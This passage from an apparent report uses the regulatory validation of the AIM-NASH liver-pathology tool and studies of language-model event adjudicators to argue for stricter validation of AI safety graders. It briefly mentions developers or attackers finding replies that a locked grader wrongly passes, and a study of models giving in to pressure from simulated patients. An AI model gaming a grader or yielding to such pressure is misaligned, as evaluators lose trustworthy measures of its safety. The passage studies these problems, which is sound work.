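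| Feature | Unaided pathologists | Pathologist with tool | Difference (95% interval) | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

The tool helped with the two features that pathologists find hardest but made no measurable difference to the other two. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) reports the same pattern. FDA (2025) more cautiously describes the assisted readings as "similar" to those of individual pathologists.

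Agreement on inflammation was still poor with the tool, at a kappa of 0.42. The margin is also lenient where people agree so little. With enough biopsies, a tool with a kappa just above 0.2 would have passed.

The EMA objected that individual pathologists were not the most relevant comparison, because trials would use the tool in place of a panel. PathAI therefore built a second panel verdict from the unaided readings. The assisted readings stayed within the margin, but agreed with the reference label slightly less than the second panel did. Safety evaluators who replace a majority vote with a grader should likewise compare the grader with a second panel's majority vote instead of with the average annotator.

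The EMA also asked for false-positive and false-negative rates, because kappa does not show the direction of errors. Many of these trials require stage 2 or 3 fibrosis for entry. The tool was 9.3 percentage points better than unaided pathologists at identifying it, but 8.6 points worse at ruling it out. Youden's J therefore barely changed, but a trial using the tool would probably enrol more patients who did not qualify.

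The reference panel was not fully independent of the developer. PathAI chose the panel's members partly for their earlier work for the company, and they came from the same network as the ten pathologists whose scores had trained the tool. If pathologists in that network share scoring habits, the tool may have learned them and agreed with the panel more than it would with outside experts. The EMA accepted the pathologists' qualifications but recommended that any future study include other regions, because all the validation data came from the United States.

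### Testing repeatability

PathAI ran the tool five times on the same images and got identical scores. It then had about 150 slides scanned again on different days, and the scores agreed 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. When three sites scanned the slides with different machines and operators, agreement fell to between 85% and 91%. The target was to show agreement above 85%. The tool met this target for all four features on one scanner, but across sites it did so only for ballooning. It was still much more consistent than pathologists, pairs of whom agreed on 45% to 70% of scores.

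A safety evaluator could likewise submit the same reply several times, then again with changes to the reply's formatting or the rubric's wording that don't change the meaning. If AIM-NASH had been tested only on repeated identical inputs, it would have looked perfectly stable.

### What the pathologist can change

The FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation". But in the workflow that the EMA describes, a pathologist accepts the tool's score if it is within one point of their own. Otherwise, they reject it and the biopsy goes to a second pathologist. In the main study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point on 15% to 22% of biopsies, depending on the feature, and by two points on only 0.3% to 1.8%. The tool's score therefore nearly always stood, which explains why the table shows such similar results with and without a pathologist.

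A one-point difference in score can decide whether a patient counts as a treatment success. A phase 3 trial of the drug resmetirom, for example, counted a one-stage improvement in fibrosis as a success if the rest of the disease had not worsened. If a patient's fibrosis has not changed but the tool scores it one stage too low after treatment, the pathologist will normally approve a false success.

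The rule is meant to keep individual pathologists' habits out of the scores. That is reasonable if the tool is more consistent than they are, but it means the pathologist serves more to catch gross errors and unusable slides than to give a second opinion. Pathologists who see the tool's score first may also drift towards it, as people do with other suggested labels. With the tool, kappas between pathologists rose to between 0.91 and 1, but this agreement doesn't show that their scores were right, because they were mostly approving the same machine's score.

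The EMA advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between slides scored by the machine and slides that people scored after the machine's score was rejected. AI developers who say people review their grader's verdicts should publish how often reviewers overturn a verdict and which verdicts the rules allow them to overturn.

### Re-scoring finished trials

PathAI also gave the EMA results from five drug trials that the tool had re-scored without a pathologist. One was an earlier, phase 2 trial of resmetirom. The table shows the share of patients whose combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning improved by at least two points.

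| Reader | Resmetirom | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-NASH | 41% | 19% | 22 points |
| Central pathologist | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
| Second pathologist | 42% | 19% | 23 points |

All three found a statistically significant benefit, but the response rate on the drug alone was 41% or 56%, depending on the reader.

In a trial of pegbelfermin, the benefit was significant with the tool's scores but not with the pathologists'. The tool may have detected a real effect that noise in the human scores had hidden, or it may have produced a false one, and re-scoring can't show which. In a semaglutide trial, the tool's scores showed a clearer relationship between dose and response, but smaller benefits at the lower doses. The overall conclusions of the other two trials did not change. Because the tool's changes went in both directions, the EMA saw no sign of systematic bias. Five trials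 presented by the developer are modest evidence for that, but they do test how the tool affects a trial's main result. Most validation studies of safety graders include no equivalent test.

### Remaining doubts and version changes

Mild disease was rare in the main study, where under 1% of biopsies had no fibrosis. For separating the two lowest fibrosis stages from the rest, the interval for the tool's disadvantage extended to −0.129, beyond the margin. The EMA accepted this partly because the trials mostly enrol sicker patients. PathAI also missed one of its own targets, for the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the tool detects ballooning.

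The qualification covers only the locked version of the tool. PathAI must validate the tool again after major changes, and several such changes may require a new qualification. Even minor changes have to appear in the application for any drug whose trials used the tool, because the EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. The agency worried that small changes could add up, and that accuracy could decline as scanners, procedures or patients changed, even if the software did not. PathAI plans to compare the tool's results on new cases with expert consensus and investigate any marked shift in disagreement.

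### Language models as event adjudicators

Researchers have also tested language models on the work of adjudication committees. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to decide whether deaths in Eli Lilly's trials were cardiovascular. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Fu-LLM, to extract events from calls to patients in a Chinese heart-scan trial.

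Two later studies also each recalculated a trial's result. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built on OpenAI's o1-mini in PARADISE-MI, a trial of sacubitril/valsartan after a heart attack. *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues, 2026) developed an algorithm on one heart trial and adapted it to another, EUCLID, using only 20 suspected events of each type.

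| Study | Reference label | Cases | Errors against that label | Trial result: model vs people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivarajkumar and colleagues | Expert adjudication | Deaths, number not given | 32% wrong | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | Trained annotators | 1,046 interviews | Sensitivity 97.5%, specificity 95.0% | Not tested |
| Marti-Castellote and colleagues | Physician committee | 1,281 possible events | Disagreed on 14% of deaths, 24% of heart attacks, 16% of strokes | Hazard ratio 0.91 vs 0.90 |
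| Vemulapalli and colleagues | Human adjudication | 13,885 suspected events | Sensitivity 86.4%, specificity 99.4% | Hazard ratio 0.98 vs 1.02 |

The general-purpose models in these studies are several generations old, so current ones would probably make fewer errors. The flaws in how the researchers tested the models matter more here.

Sivarajkumar and colleagues report 68% accuracy but not sensitivity, specificity or the share of deaths that were cardiovascular. If that share was 70%, always answering "cardiovascular" would have been more accurate. They also had another language model grade the written reasoning. It gave 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency and 0.96 for following the guidelines, although about a third of the verdicts were wrong. It gave only 0.31 for getting the timeline right.

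### When the reference label is the weak point

Shi and colleagues used two reference labels. Annotators who heard only the telephone recordings supplied the "silver" label. The trial's committee, which also had medical records, supplied the "gold" label for deaths and coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries using a catheter). Fu-LLM matched the silver label on 92% of answers about "surgery", the word callers had used because patients might not recognise the name of the procedure.

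Agreement with the committee's verdicts on angiography fell to 56% for the annotators and 53% for Fu-LLM. These figures apparently understate agreement by counting every interview in which surgery never came up as an error. But the published percentages also imply that the annotators recorded surgery in only about 77 of the 120 interviews with patients who had undergone angiography, and in about 94 interviews with patients who had not. Fu-LLM had learned to reproduce a label that was a poor guide to whether a patient had undergone angiography. A safety grader trained on labels for willingness to comply could have the same problem if evaluators used it to measure how useful a model's responses would be to an attacker.

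Shi and colleagues compared error rates between the trial's two arms, a check that is rare for safety graders. Sensitivity was 96.9% in one arm and 98.1% in the other, and specificity was about 95% in both. A separate analysis found that the treatment arm was associated with whether Fu-LLM matched the annotators on medication use. This association may be chance, given how many factors were tested, but it shows why a single pooled comparison is not enough.

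### Sending uncertain cases to people

The system that Marti-Castellote and colleagues tested gave confident verdicts on 59% of events. Those verdicts matched the committee's for 97% of deaths, 89% of heart attacks and 88% of strokes. The published totals imply a match rate of only about 61% to 66% for the remaining events, so the system's confidence helped predict whether its verdict would match the committee's. But if people reviewed only the uncertain cases, they would not check about 60 confident verdicts that differed from the committee's.

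Vemulapalli and colleagues had people decide the 30% of cases about which their algorithm was least certain, which raised sensitivity from 86.4% to 95.6%. Part of that gain was automatic, because the human verdicts on those cases were also the reference labels. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead bases confidence on how clinicians judged earlier cases, and gives the model each new human decision as a precedent. The paper tests this method in simulations with 136 cancer patients.

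The similar hazard ratios are weaker evidence than they look. PARADISE-MI and EUCLID, like PRECIOUS, are easy tests because they found no significant difference between treatments on these outcomes. GPT-4 missed 24% of EUCLID's events, yet its hazard ratio was 1.06, close to the 1.02 from human reviewers. A trial with a clear benefit, or one as close to the significance threshold as PARAGON-HF, would be a harder test. Reproducing an absolute figure is also harder. According to Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025), a Claude-based system used by the data company Flatiron Health gave nearly the same estimates of progression-free survival as trained people did in 14 types of cancer.

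### What safety graders have to show

No regulator appears to require comparable evidence for safety graders. The right-hand column below describes common practice in the validation studies covered earlier.

| Evidence | AIM-NASH | Typical safety grader |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | One disease, one scanner, trials only | Rarely stated |
| Reference label | Two experts and a blinded tie-breaker, 1,501 biopsies | One to three annotators, 50 to 500 outputs |
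| Pass mark | Fixed before the main study | Usually none |
| Repeatability | Same image, new scan, new site | Seldom reported |
| Effect on the final result | Five trials re-scored | Rarely tested |
| New versions | Locked, with every change reported | No common rule |

Medical researchers don't hold their own chatbot graders to the AIM-NASH standard either. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three physicians checked a grader on 108 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had scored them. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tests whether models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients, two physicians rated 95 conversations. The grading panel of three language models agreed with them almost perfectly on whether the tested model had given in (kappas of 0.94 and 0.96). But the panel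 was more lenient in judging refusals appropriate, which a validation that reported only the first label would have missed. It counted 56% of conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 49% and 44% for the physicians.

The full list would be excessive for a research paper comparing two defences, but it seems reasonable for a grader whose verdict determines whether a company releases a model, since a wrong verdict could affect millions of users.

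### Years of review and months of change

The main objection to reviewing safety graders this way is that it would take too long. PathAI received advice from the EMA in 2021, submitted its evidence in June 2023 and got a final opinion in February 2025. Other tools have taken about as long. FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) for a safety biomarker came nearly two years after the agency had received the full evidence. By the time a safety grader got through review on that schedule, developers would have replaced the models it was tested on and attackers would have found new methods.

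AIM-NASH also has an easier task in one respect, because liver tissue doesn't adapt to the grader. If developers train against a locked safety grader, or attackers can test prompts on it, they may find replies it wrongly passes. Locking a grader for years could therefore make it less reliable.

These are good reasons not to copy the approval process, but evaluators should still collect the evidence, which need not take years. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that the AIM-NASH validation used 13,000 independent readings. At two minutes each, people could label that many short chatbot replies in about 430 hours, or just over a week for a team of ten. Long agent transcripts and technical answers would take much longer.

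A workable compromise is to approve a testing procedure instead of a particular grader. Evaluators would set the permitted uses, the margin and the required tests in advance, then repeat the relevant tests whenever the grader, the model or the attack changed. The EMA notes that regulators elsewhere are discussing similar plans for medical AI, but that no established framework exists yet.

Shi and colleagues show what can happen without such tests. They gave GPT-4 the same task on three dates, using interviews from one hospital. The last column applies the measured error rates to an invented safety evaluation in which 10% of outputs are unsafe on every date.

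| Date | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 96.1% | 90.8% | 17.9% |
| January 2024 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 26.8% |
| April 2025 | 91.7% | 97.5% | 11.4% |

GPT-4's overall agreement with the annotators was 87.5% on the first date and 87.3% on the last, so a routine agreement check would not have revealed a problem. Yet the reported failure rate would have fallen by more than half between January 2024 and April 2025 without any improvement in the model under test.
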